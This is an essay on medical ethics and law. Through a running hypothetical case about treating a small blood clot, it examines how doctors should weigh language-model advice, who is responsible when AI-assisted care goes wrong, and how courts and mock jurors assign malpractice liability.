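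As'ad, Faran and Joharji (2025), in *AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)*, want to bring the model's reasoning into the conversation between doctor and patient. One part of their proposed system predicts risks, and another explains them in terms that fit the patient's concerns and reading level. If a patient is worried about surgery, the system could give more prominence to the alternatives. This could save time and help patients follow the argument, but As'ad and colleagues illustrate it only with an imagined stroke case. One risk is that a patient who mentions a fear of bleeding might get an explanation that dwells on bleeding and plays down the clot. The explanation should adapt its language to the patient while still giving the probabilities for every option.

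*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) objects that patients can't reasonably judge between a doctor and an AI system when they aren't equipped to assess either. This is right about disputes over facts, such as whether the 75-year-old's risk of a bleed is 3 percent or 6 percent. But the 75-year-old is as well placed as anyone to judge how bad a bleed would be for them.

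That distinction also helps decide whether doctors should tell patients about a disagreement with an AI system, a question Pozzi and Jongsma leave open in *EMBRACING HUMAN-AI DISAGREEMENT IN MEDICINE*. Agreement among experts tends to reassure patients, so doctors may be tempted to keep quiet. If Parker has found that the model misread the scan, telling the patient may only add worry. If the choice between the two plans depends on how much the patient fears each outcome, Parker has to describe both, because the patient can't choose a plan they haven't heard about.

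### When a system contradicts the patient

Salloch and Eriksen's example of the opioid score showed how a system can lead a doctor to disbelieve a patient. Pozzi and Durán (2024), in *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, examine the US programs that produce such scores. Doctors who see the scores don't know how the software calculates them, and the underlying data don't necessarily indicate misuse. Law enforcement helped develop the programs, and doctors are under pressure to act on the results. Some patients have lost their medication or their doctor as a result.

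Pozzi and Durán call this epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. They are especially concerned with epistemic objectification, which means treating a person as a mere source of data. Edward Craig's distinction between informants and indicators, applied earlier to language models, also applies to patients. A doctor who takes the 75-year-old's blood pressure but ignores their account of what happened on anticoagulants uses the patient only as an indicator.

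Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, asks for better evidence before anyone makes this charge. In Fricker's theory, disbelieving someone is an injustice of this kind only if prejudice causes it, and few researchers have checked whether prejudice is why doctors discount patients' statements. Automation bias is much better documented, but a doctor can trust a computer too much without being prejudiced against the patient. A doctor may also have good reason to doubt a patient's statement. Hummel argues that better care might sometimes outweigh even a real injustice of this kind, so critics also need to show how the system affects patients overall.

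Hummel is right that the charge needs evidence of its cause, and that the cause affects the remedy, since training doctors about prejudice won't help much if the problem is a misleading score on the screen. But if Parker dismisses a true report of bleeding because the model rated the risk acceptable, the patient may bleed again whether or not prejudice played a part. The model's recommendation also doesn't contradict the patient's account if the model had no information about the earlier episode.

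Researchers could test the charge more directly by showing doctors the same statement from patients of different ages, sexes or ethnic groups, with and without a conflicting AI recommendation. If the recommendation lowered belief in every patient about equally, automation bias would be the likelier explanation. If it lowered belief in some groups much more than in others, the evidence of prejudice would be stronger. Hummel notes that the people who decide what counts as evidence of this injustice may themselves fail to listen to those who suffer it, a difficulty that no experiment removes.

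### When the patient brings a model's argument

Patients can consult language models too. The 75-year-old might arrive with a printout that says small clots often need no treatment, and add that three chatbots agreed. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests medical chatbots with a similar simulated patient, who first reports that another AI reached a different conclusion, then gives that AI's reasoning, and finally claims that several AIs agree. The chatbot is supposed to judge the evidence for itself and not defer to the other systems, and the same standard suits a doctor.

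Agreement among three chatbots is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts. Suppose a chatbot is four times as likely to support monitoring if monitoring is the better plan as it is if monitoring is not. Starting from even odds, one chatbot's support raises the probability that monitoring is better to 80 percent. Three independent answers in favor would raise it to over 98 percent. But if all three chatbots learned from the same articles and would make the same mistake, the second and third answers add nothing, and the probability stays at 80 percent. It could be lower if the patient worded the questions in a way that encouraged that answer.

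Patients may not make this correction themselves. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a study by Kapania and colleagues in which users in India often treated AI judgments as correct and safe, regardless of the stakes. Parker can't assume that the patient has checked the argument, but rejecting it because a chatbot wrote it would be equally careless. Parker can look up the claim that small clots may not need treatment, and some evidence supports it.

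The whole conversation would help Parker more than the conclusion alone. The patient may have left out the kidney disease, or the chatbot may have assumed a different kind of clot. Parker can correct such errors without treating the patient as foolish for asking. The patient's own messages may be the most useful part, because someone who says little in a busy emergency department may have described the last bleed to a chatbot at length.

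## Deciding who must answer for the decision

Suppose Dr. Parker gives way and prescribes the full dose, and two days later the 75-year-old has a serious bleed. A court may decide who has to pay. The moral questions are who has to justify the decision and whether the patient can fairly blame anyone for it.

A bleed alone doesn't show that anyone did wrong. On the illustrative figures used earlier, 6 in 100 such patients would have a major bleed on the full dose, including some for whom that dose was the right choice. Responsibility is harder to assign when the recommendation was mistaken and came from a system that nobody fully understood.

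### The responsibility gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument starts from ordinary objects. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions, whether printed or just understood, give the user control by specifying what the object will do. Nobody can write such instructions for a learning machine. Step by step, the argument goes:

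1. People are responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case. They didn't write its behavior line by line, and they can't work out that behavior by reading the numbers that training produced.
3. The people who use the machine can't predict or control it either.
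4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that these machines do.

Matthias was writing about machines that act on their own and keep learning while in use, such as an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in a building and strands an executive on the 34th floor. The second premise is weaker for a language model, because its developer can usually test the same version that doctors will use. The premise still partly holds, because the model's answer depends on what the doctor types and nobody can test every wording. The argument also covers only makers and users, not a hospital that buys a system for its doctors.

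The third premise is the most doubtful in Parker's case, because the model only recommends and Parker prescribes. Matthias considered having an expert verify every result from a system that finds lung cancer cells in biopsy images, but dismissed the idea because the system was meant for places without an expert. That objection doesn't apply to Parker's hospital, which has one. But Matthias also thought that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do, and Parker's model may have learned from far more cases than Parker has seen. So whether the third premise holds depends on what Parker could find out about this recommendation.

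### Testing the argument on three kinds of advice

Suppose first that the model gave a reason Parker could check. Its argument rested on the death rate of up to 30 percent, and a few minutes' reading would have shown that this figure covers lung clots in general. The third premise then fails. Parker could have found the facts and controlled the prescription, so relying on the figure without checking it was ordinary carelessness.

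Suppose instead that the model relied on a false claim that similar patients had done best on the full dose. Parker couldn't check the claim, but could see that it cited no study. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) points out that doctors always decide under uncertainty. If a cancer doesn't respond to treatment, we ask whether what the doctor knew about the likely response justified the choice. We can likewise ask whether it was reasonable to rely on an AI system without knowing how it would perform for this patient. The article holds the designer responsible for the system's design and performance. On this view, Parker answers for relying on the claim, and the company answers for a product that makes such claims without support.

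The argument for a responsibility gap is most convincing when the system gives no reasons. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a hypothetical radiologist who suspects that a tumor is malignant, while a system with a better record rates it as benign with high confidence. The radiologist has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumor is malignant and the patient dies. Without the system, the radiologist would have been right. But he could not find out why it disagreed with him, and deferring to the system with the better record looks reasonable. The developers may also have worked carefully.

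Some philosophers reply that nobody is to blame in such a case because nobody did wrong. They argue that if a tested system improves care overall and doctors generally accept it, following it is permissible even when it fails. Lang and colleagues object that this assumes accepted practice is morally good enough. The objection is fair, but the reply still has some force because medicine already includes harms without fault, such as a rare allergic reaction to a properly chosen drug. Matthias also accepts that when a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society as a whole bears the cost.

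But blame isn't all that can go missing. Lang and colleagues distinguish four gaps:

- **Anticipation:** nobody can foresee which patients the system will get wrong.
- **Explanation:** nobody can tell the patient why the system recommended what it did.
- **Accountability:** nobody takes responsibility for the harm afterwards.
- **Correction:** nobody can make sure that the same error doesn't happen again.

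A patient who accepts that nobody was at fault may still want an explanation and some assurance that the hospital will try to prevent the same thing from happening again. A language model's reasons can help with the explanation when Parker can check them. They help much less with anticipating or correcting errors, because they may not reflect what produced the recommendation.

### Keeping the doctor accountable

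In an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman, who worked on several of the trials described earlier, argue that accountability is the doctor's lasting role. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI already matches or beats doctors at some diagnostic tasks and will keep improving. Their argument is about treatment, where doctors must choose which risks a particular patient should accept. Many patients differ from those in treatment trials or want something the trials didn't measure. Parsons and Rodman conclude that good care often departs from the technically correct answer, and that "someone must answer for that deviation."

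Parsons and Rodman also think that having to answer for a decision improves it. A doctor who expects to see the patient again will consider which choice would preserve the relationship if things went badly, while an AI system has nothing to lose. But they add that a doctor really owns a decision only if he or she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome, so a doctor who signs whatever the model recommends doesn't really own it.

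By contrast, according to Advisory Board (2026), an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that generative AI rivals or outperforms physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests and prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and it opposes having physicians work alongside AI tools. The title of Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) suggests that a supervising doctor could eventually make the results worse. If so, keeping the doctor in charge for the sake of accountability would harm some patients.

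This objection is serious where there is a right answer to find. It has less force in Parker's case, where the guidelines don't settle the choice and the patient's fear of bleeding might. And if a hospital let a model treat patients alone, the people who made that decision would have to answer for it. Lang and colleagues describe this as tracing responsibility back to whoever delegated the task, and they credit the view to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. So Parsons and Rodman give good reasons why a person must answer for a treatment, but not why that person must always be the doctor at the bedside.

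A personal stake can also distort a decision by favoring whatever is easiest to defend, as in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example.

### Blame without control

Others think that making the doctor accountable lets the wrong people off. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) explains that the researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which excessive responsibility falls on the nearest human operator. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ranisch makes a similar accusation in the title of the commentary *Scapegoat-in-the-Loop* (2024), a play on "human in the loop". Toro-Tobon argues that relying on a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors without giving patients a dependable safeguard.

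This objection rests on the principle that people should answer only for what they can control. Parker didn't train the model, choose it for the hospital or decide how many patients to see in a shift. If checking the model's argument takes 15 minutes and the hospital allows four, Parker has the authority to overrule the model but usually not the time to judge whether to do so. One doctor interviewed for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* pointed out that doctors sign the orders, then asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" In surveys cited by *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often pointed to developers and institutions. Each group's answer may be partly self-serving, so the surveys don't settle who is right.

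In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors examine the burden this puts on doctors, which they call "immense, almost superhuman", according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors, but leave them to work out when to follow or override it. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* calls this a "no-win" position. Myers and his co-authors fear that the extra work and worry will add to burnout and cause errors.

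They want hospitals to take over part of this burden by giving doctors checklists, tracking patients' outcomes to learn where the AI does well or badly, and letting doctors practice in simulations. Hospitals are better placed than individual doctors to do the tracking because they see more cases. Suppose the model is wrong about 5 percent of small clots and Parker sees 20 small clots a year. Parker would see about one such error a year, too few to reveal a pattern, while a hospital group with 50 such doctors would see about 50. It would be unfair to blame Parker for missing a pattern that only the hospital could have found.

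The scapegoat objection is therefore convincing about faults in the model and about working conditions, but it doesn't excuse Parker from answering for the prescription. Parker knew about the past bleeding and the patient's fear, and could have asked which outcome the patient dreaded more.

### Dividing responsibility by task

If several people had some control, it seems natural to divide the responsibility among them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the treating doctor most of it, unless the technology has a fault the doctor could not have foreseen or discovered. In a survey for *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, one respondent wanted hospitals to take responsibility and have strict procedures for buying AI, since clinicians often don't choose the systems they use.

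Lang and colleagues propose a more detailed division of responsibility. Doctors and hospitals would explain decisions to patients and take responsibility for past harm, while developers and their companies would anticipate and correct errors. Each would accept these responsibilities voluntarily, even for errors that were not strictly their fault. In Lang and colleagues' view, accepting is admirable and refusing is wrong but not blameworthy, with no comfortable option in between.

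The last part is hard to accept, because people can normally be blamed for wrongs they could have avoided. Lang and colleagues' reason for calling refusal wrong also points to a simpler view. Developers and hospitals knew that the system would sometimes fail for reasons nobody could reconstruct, and chose to use it anyway. People who knowingly expose others to a risk already have duties to them, including to watch for harm and respond when it happens. Those duties close much of the supposed gap. The division of tasks is still useful, and it doesn't need to be voluntary.

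Hospitals could also do more of the correcting than this division suggests. Lang and colleagues describe a New York hospital that introduced a new discharge policy with extra checklists after it sent home a 12-year-old boy who soon died of sepsis. Parker's hospital can't retrain the model, but it could require a second review whenever the model recommends a full dose for someone who has bled before.

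*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) shows why it matters how responsibility is shared. Liu and Wu randomly assigned physicians to four groups, and the final analysis included 24 from each. Everyone diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and rationale, and could revise their answer if it differed from the model's. One group read that physicians bore full responsibility, and another read that physicians shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group got reminders of responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic" responsibility. A control group got no instructions about responsibility.

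| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference to their accuracy. This counts somewhat against Parsons and Rodman's claim that having to answer for a decision improves it, though reading a sentence on a screen is a poor substitute for being responsible for a patient the doctor will see again. When doctors were told that responsibility was equally shared, their confidence matched their accuracy less well. They may also have been less accurate, but that difference could be due to chance.

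Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often than those in the other two, but only the dynamic group clearly benefited, presumably because its doctors were better at telling which advice to accept. The gain is large for such a small change, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before hospitals rely on it. Liu and Wu also warn that doctors may start to ignore frequent reminders. Reminders don't help when the doctor and the model make the same mistake. Still, the results suggest that telling each person what to do and when works better than announcing that everyone is equally responsible.

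### Whether the model can be responsible

Some people would give software part of the responsibility, though nobody in this debate proposes punishing it. In the experiments reported in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants assigned some responsibility even to AI assistants that people used only as tools. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* cites an experiment in which people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to similar degrees for the same kind of act.

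These findings show what people think, and people could be wrong, but there is also an argument for the same conclusion. Lang and colleagues point out that if a human colleague had supplied half the reasoning behind a bad decision, we would normally blame the doctor less. It seems strange for the doctor to carry all the blame because the other contributor was a machine. A defender of partial responsibility could add that a language model comes close to being answerable, since anyone can ask it to justify its advice and get a relevant reply.

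However, that reply may have little to do with what produced the advice, and the model may have no record of the case the next day. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue that moral agency requires autonomy and sentience, which AI systems lack. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) adds that trusting a clinician places an obligation on them, which can't happen with an AI system. Blaming the system for a fatal misdiagnosis would seem misguided.

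Blaming the model may also protect the people behind it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* cites another experiment, in which participants read about AI failures based on real events. When the description included a moral violation, they judged the AI more harshly, but not the organization, programmers or users behind it. This practical objection would remain even if an AI system became sentient and could mind being blamed. Parker's share of the blame should shrink when the model contributed more to the error, as the defender argues, but the rest should go to the people who built, sold or installed the model.

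### Whether getting reasons raises or lowers the doctor's share

A written argument could make Parker more responsible for a mistake, because it gave Parker a chance to spot the flaw. It could also make Parker less responsible, because relying on well-argued advice seems more reasonable than following an instruction given without reasons. The answer depends mainly on whether Parker could check the argument and how hard that would be.

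Suppose a checkable claim is wrong in 20 of 1,000 recommendations, and a three-minute check catches 80 percent of these errors. Checking all 1,000 takes 50 hours and catches 16 errors. If a quarter of the errors would have led to a serious bleed, the checks prevent four bleeds, at 12.5 hours each. For an unsourced claim with the same error rate, a check might take 30 minutes and catch only 10 percent of the errors. Doctors would then spend 500 hours to catch two errors, or about 1,000 hours for every bleed prevented. It is reasonable to expect Parker to make the three-minute check, but not to make the 30-minute check in every case. Parker can instead give the unsourced claim little weight, which takes no time.

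Reasons a doctor can check therefore increase the doctor's responsibility, but only for errors the doctor had no separate duty to look for. Parker should have read the bleeding history whatever the model wrote about it. A reason matters more when it concerns something Parker might not otherwise have looked into, such as how a rarely used drug behaves in someone with kidney disease.

Reasons that a doctor can't check shouldn't reduce the doctor's blame much. A model can write a persuasive argument for a bad recommendation, so persuasiveness is a poor excuse for following one. Evidence that the model does well on similar decisions can make reliance reasonable, and Parker could have that evidence without seeing any reasons. As evidence that models' explanations can mislead becomes widely known, a doctor who takes a fluent argument at face value has less of an excuse.

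### Four familiar sources of advice

Doctors already rely on advice and information they haven't verified, and medicine has well-established expectations about who answers for it. The table compares a language model with four familiar sources.

| Source | What a model shares with it | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | It states general medical facts that a doctor can look up elsewhere | Editors review a textbook before doctors read it, but nobody reviews a model's answer first |
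| Laboratory test | Doctors rely on its record without following how it produced the result | A test has known error rates, and its result doesn't depend on what the doctor hopes to find |
| Specialist colleague | It discusses this patient and responds to objections | A specialist can examine the patient and has to answer for the advice |
| Trainee | It can be confidently wrong, so someone has to check its work | A trainee learns from the supervisor and usually knows less, while a model may know more |

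The textbook comparison fits the model's general claims about clots and drugs. If Parker could easily have looked up a claim and didn't, the model's error is only a partial excuse. The comparison fits the model's recommendation poorly, because a textbook doesn't tell Parker what to prescribe for this patient.

Parker usually isn't to blame for trusting a wrong laboratory result, unless the result plainly conflicted with other findings. The laboratory has to maintain quality and investigate the error. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly suggests that using AI is little different from using drugs and devices, provided doctors can evaluate the evidence. That comparison would fit a model that the hospital had tested on several hundred patients with small clots and found reliable, but no such test exists for Parker's decision.

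The comparison with a specialist is the most misleading about responsibility, and also the most tempting, because the conversation feels similar. A hematologist who gives bad advice takes on part of the blame, which reduces Parker's share. One respondent to the PEG-AI survey applied similar reasoning to machines, and thought it would be unfair to praise or blame a clinician when an AI system acts independently, almost like another professional. But the model can't take on the hematologist's share of the blame. Unless the company or hospital accepts that share, Parker may get all the blame, or the patient may find that nobody will answer for the decision.

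The best starting point is to treat an untested recommendation like a trainee's plan, which a supervising doctor has to check before approving. The weakness of this approach is that supervision normally depends on the supervisor knowing more than the trainee. Parker can judge whether the model took the bleeding history into account, but perhaps not whether it interpreted a rare genetic result correctly. Parker should take such a question to a specialist instead of just approving the model's answer.

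### Less credit for success, as much blame for harm

In *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), the philosopher John Danaher summarizes an argument he made with several colleagues. People deserve credit for a good result only if they put in effort or showed some talent, but they can be blamed for a bad one just for being careless. Someone who uses a language model puts in less effort and so deserves less credit for a success, but is still to blame for carelessness.

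Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public agrees. Their 1,802 participants in four countries read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. The post turns out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved. The table shows how the average rating changed when Robin used a standard language model rather than none.

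| Country | Change in credit for a useful post | Change in blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

Data from Singapore did not allow this comparison. In the other three countries, participants gave Robin less credit for writing with a model than for writing unaided but did not clearly blame Robin less, and British participants blamed Robin more. When the model had been trained on Robin's own earlier writing, Robin got about as much credit as for writing unaided. *Intelligence brings responsibility* reports that people praised AI assistants more than they blamed them, which may be the other half of this pattern.

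The story concerned a blog post rather than a prescription, and Robin was careless in every version, so the results don't show how people would judge a doctor who had checked the model's reasons and still made a mistake. Part of the pattern is also fair, since Parker deserves little credit for approving a correct recommendation without thinking, but considerable credit for noticing that the model had overlooked the size of the clot. But if people routinely credit the model for successes and blame the doctor for failures, doctors will have a reason to avoid useful advice, or to use it without saying so. Earp and colleagues make a similar point about generative AI in general.

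### What the doctor must be able to tell the patient

Whatever the law requires, Parker owes the patient an explanation on request, because patients can't properly agree to a treatment unless they can find out why the doctor recommends it. Lang and colleagues cite the bioethicist Ryan Felder, who warns that an unexplainable recommendation can violate the right to informed consent. Patients in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also consistently stressed the need for a clearly identifiable human decision-maker.

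Explaining how language models work would rarely help patients. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) reports that too much technical detail can overwhelm patients and lead them to defer to the doctor. A more useful explanation would cover what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its known weaknesses for certain patient groups, and the alternatives.

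For the 75-year-old, that might take two minutes. Parker could say that the scan shows a small clot, that the model recommends a full-dose anticoagulant, and that nobody has tested its advice on many patients with both a small clot and a history of bleeding. Parker could give the chances of another clot and of a serious bleed under each plan, including a short course of the drug, and say which plan Parker prefers and why. Ankolekar suggests judging such explanations by whether patients can answer questions about these points afterwards. Parker could ask the patient to describe the options in their own words.

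Parker can't do this honestly after deferring to the model. As Ankolekar notes, a doctor who has deferred may only be passing on the system's conclusion rather than making an independent assessment. Repeating the model's argument as if it were Parker's own reasoning would mislead the patient about how much thought a doctor had given the case. If Parker is relying only on the model's record, the honest explanation is that the model has done well on similar cases and Parker has no better reason. That could be enough if the record is strong and relevant. Before speaking to the patient, Parker could close the model's answer and try to defend the plan without it, to see where the plan still depends on the model.

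It is less clear whether Parker must mention the model unasked. If Parker has confirmed every important reason elsewhere, the model has served much like a textbook, and few doctors list the textbooks they have consulted. If the recommendation depends on trust in the model, the patient should know, because that trust is part of the case for the treatment. Disclosure may make patients trust the advice less. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as somewhat less reliable and less empathic when it was labeled as written by a human and an AI than when it was labeled as written by a human alone. A doctor who hid the model's role to avoid this reaction would keep the patient's trust only by withholding something the patient might consider important.

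Parker also owes the patient an explanation after the bleed. Lang and colleagues suggest that a doctor can take responsibility by saying "it was my fault", even without believing it. This could comfort a patient, but it could also misrepresent what happened and distract from a fault in the model. Parker would do better to explain what the model recommended, what Parker did and didn't check, and why the full dose seemed right at the time. Parker can apologize for any carelessness, and the hospital can name the person who will investigate the recommendation and report back to the patient.

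## Assigning legal liability after harm

An explanation and an apology may not satisfy the 75-year-old, who could face lasting injury and large bills after the bleed. If the patient sues, a court must decide who pays, if anyone. Judges have little precedent. Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). Lawyers therefore rely on the general law of negligence, and researchers have asked mock jurors to apply it to invented cases.

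### What the patient has to prove

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who claims malpractice must prove that the doctor had a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). The duty is rarely disputed. Dr. Parker had one from the moment of taking on the patient's care.

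A doctor breaches the standard of care by falling below the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. Courts used to judge this mostly by what doctors customarily do. Tacconelli and colleagues describe a gradual move in the United States and Germany toward asking what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges rely heavily on independent medical experts they appoint.

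Parker's patient would struggle to prove a breach, because the guidelines leave the treatment of small clots to the doctor, and both the full dose and monitoring could meet the standard of care. The patient's lawyer would do better to attack how Parker decided, for instance by showing that Parker never read the bleeding history. If Parker didn't mention monitoring as an option, the patient could also claim a lack of informed consent. That claim normally requires showing that proper information would have led to a different choice, which is easier for a patient with a known dread of bleeding.

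A patient can fail to prove causation even when the doctor was careless. Suppose the court finds that any competent doctor would have chosen monitoring. On the illustrative figures used earlier, 2 in 100 such patients have a major bleed with monitoring and 6 in 100 on the full dose. Four of every six bleeds on the full dose would not have happened with monitoring, so the chance that the drug caused this patient's bleed is about 67 percent. US civil courts generally require causation to be more likely than not, so the patient would meet that test. With the short course, 3 in 100 patients bleed, and the drug causes only one of those three bleeds, so the chance falls to about 33 percent. The patient would then probably lose without other evidence that the drug caused the bleed.

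### Four possible outcomes

The model's advice counts as right here if it recommends the better plan for this patient, given what anyone could have known at the time. Parker can follow or reject the advice, whether it is right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) start from a traditional view of US law that they take from the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen. On that view, the doctor's liability depends on whether the treatment was standard care. The table applies this view to the four outcomes.

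| What the doctor does | Effect on the patient | If the treatment was standard care | If it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | No avoidable harm | Not liable | At risk if the patient comes to harm anyway |
| Follows wrong advice | Avoidable harm | Usually not liable | Probably liable |
| Rejects right advice | Avoidable harm | Usually not liable | Probably liable |
| Rejects wrong advice | No avoidable harm | Not liable | At risk if the patient comes to harm anyway |

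The model's advice does not affect the liability of a doctor who gives standard care. A doctor who departs from standard care on a model's advice takes a legal risk, even if the advice is good. Anderson, the insurer, gives doctors the same warning. Parker is legally safer because a competent doctor could choose either plan, so both count as standard care.

The standard of care may shift as consulting a model becomes normal. The share of US physicians who use AI of any kind has roughly doubled from 38 percent in 2023 (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*), but far fewer use it to help with diagnosis. On this evidence, consulting a model about a patient is not yet standard care. The investor Reid Hoffman has suggested that failing to get a second opinion from AI could one day be malpractice. *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did*, published in The American Bazaar, says his suggestion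 reverses the usual order in medicine, where doctors first see proof that a technology improves care, then adopt it, and only later treat it as standard.

Courts sometimes find doctors negligent even when they followed customary practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young. The court stressed that the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Few other courts have followed the decision, and its reasoning applies less easily to language models, because consulting one is harmless only if the doctor can resist a wrong answer.

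Even if the standard of care came to include consulting a model, doctors wouldn't necessarily have to follow its advice. Parker could read the recommendation, check the evidence and record why monitoring suited this patient better. But such a standard would probably make it easier to defend following wrong advice, because many competent doctors would have done the same. It would also make it harder to defend rejecting correct advice, because the patient's lawyer could point out that Parker had the right answer on the screen.

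### How people judge the two harmful outcomes

Tobia and colleagues tested whether ordinary people share the traditional view. In March 2020 they recruited 2,000 US adults, who read about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment always harmed the patient, so the doctor had either followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision, with higher ratings suggesting less liability.

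Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with adults in the United States and Germany. They also recruited physicians from four German academic hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The table shows the average ratings.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, gave the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
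| Followed wrong advice, gave the high dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected right advice, gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected right advice, gave the high dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

Both giving standard care and agreeing with the AI improved a doctor's rating. When two doctors gave the standard dose, every group gave a lower rating to the one who had overruled the AI to do so, although among German physicians the difference could be due to chance. On the traditional view, the two should get the same rating. When the AI recommended unusual care, participants didn't clearly favor doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care, and in 2020 they preferred the doctor who had followed it.

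Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The 2023 results don't support this prediction. Among US adults, the advantage of accepting standard advice over rejecting it was 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 in 2023, though the two studies recruited people differently, so the drop may not reflect a real change in attitudes.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI for personalized treatment, because people judged accepting and rejecting its unusual advice as equally reasonable. "Equally" is loose, because their test counted two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation. For US adults that is about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71-point advantage they treat as important. The safest reading is that people didn't penalize doctors heavily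 for following unusual advice in this one cancer case.

Participants also rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict, and they did so without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

### Radiologists who overruled the AI

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 lay people for a verdict on radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain that led to irreversible damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient was treated too late and died.

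The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the facts. The table gives the results for the brain bleed, drawn from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

| What participants read | Share siding with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | just over 56% |
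| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it misses things | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI found it, and participants learned its error rate | lower than without the error rate |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI also missed it. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so Bernstein calls the extra liability an "AI penalty".

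Some penalty is reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a specific warning may have been more careless than one who never got a warning. How much more careless depends on how often the warnings are false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of these along with 98 normal scans. About 84 percent of its warnings are then false, and a radiologist has to overrule most of them to do the job properly. Jurors who know only that this warning was right can easily overlook the false ones.

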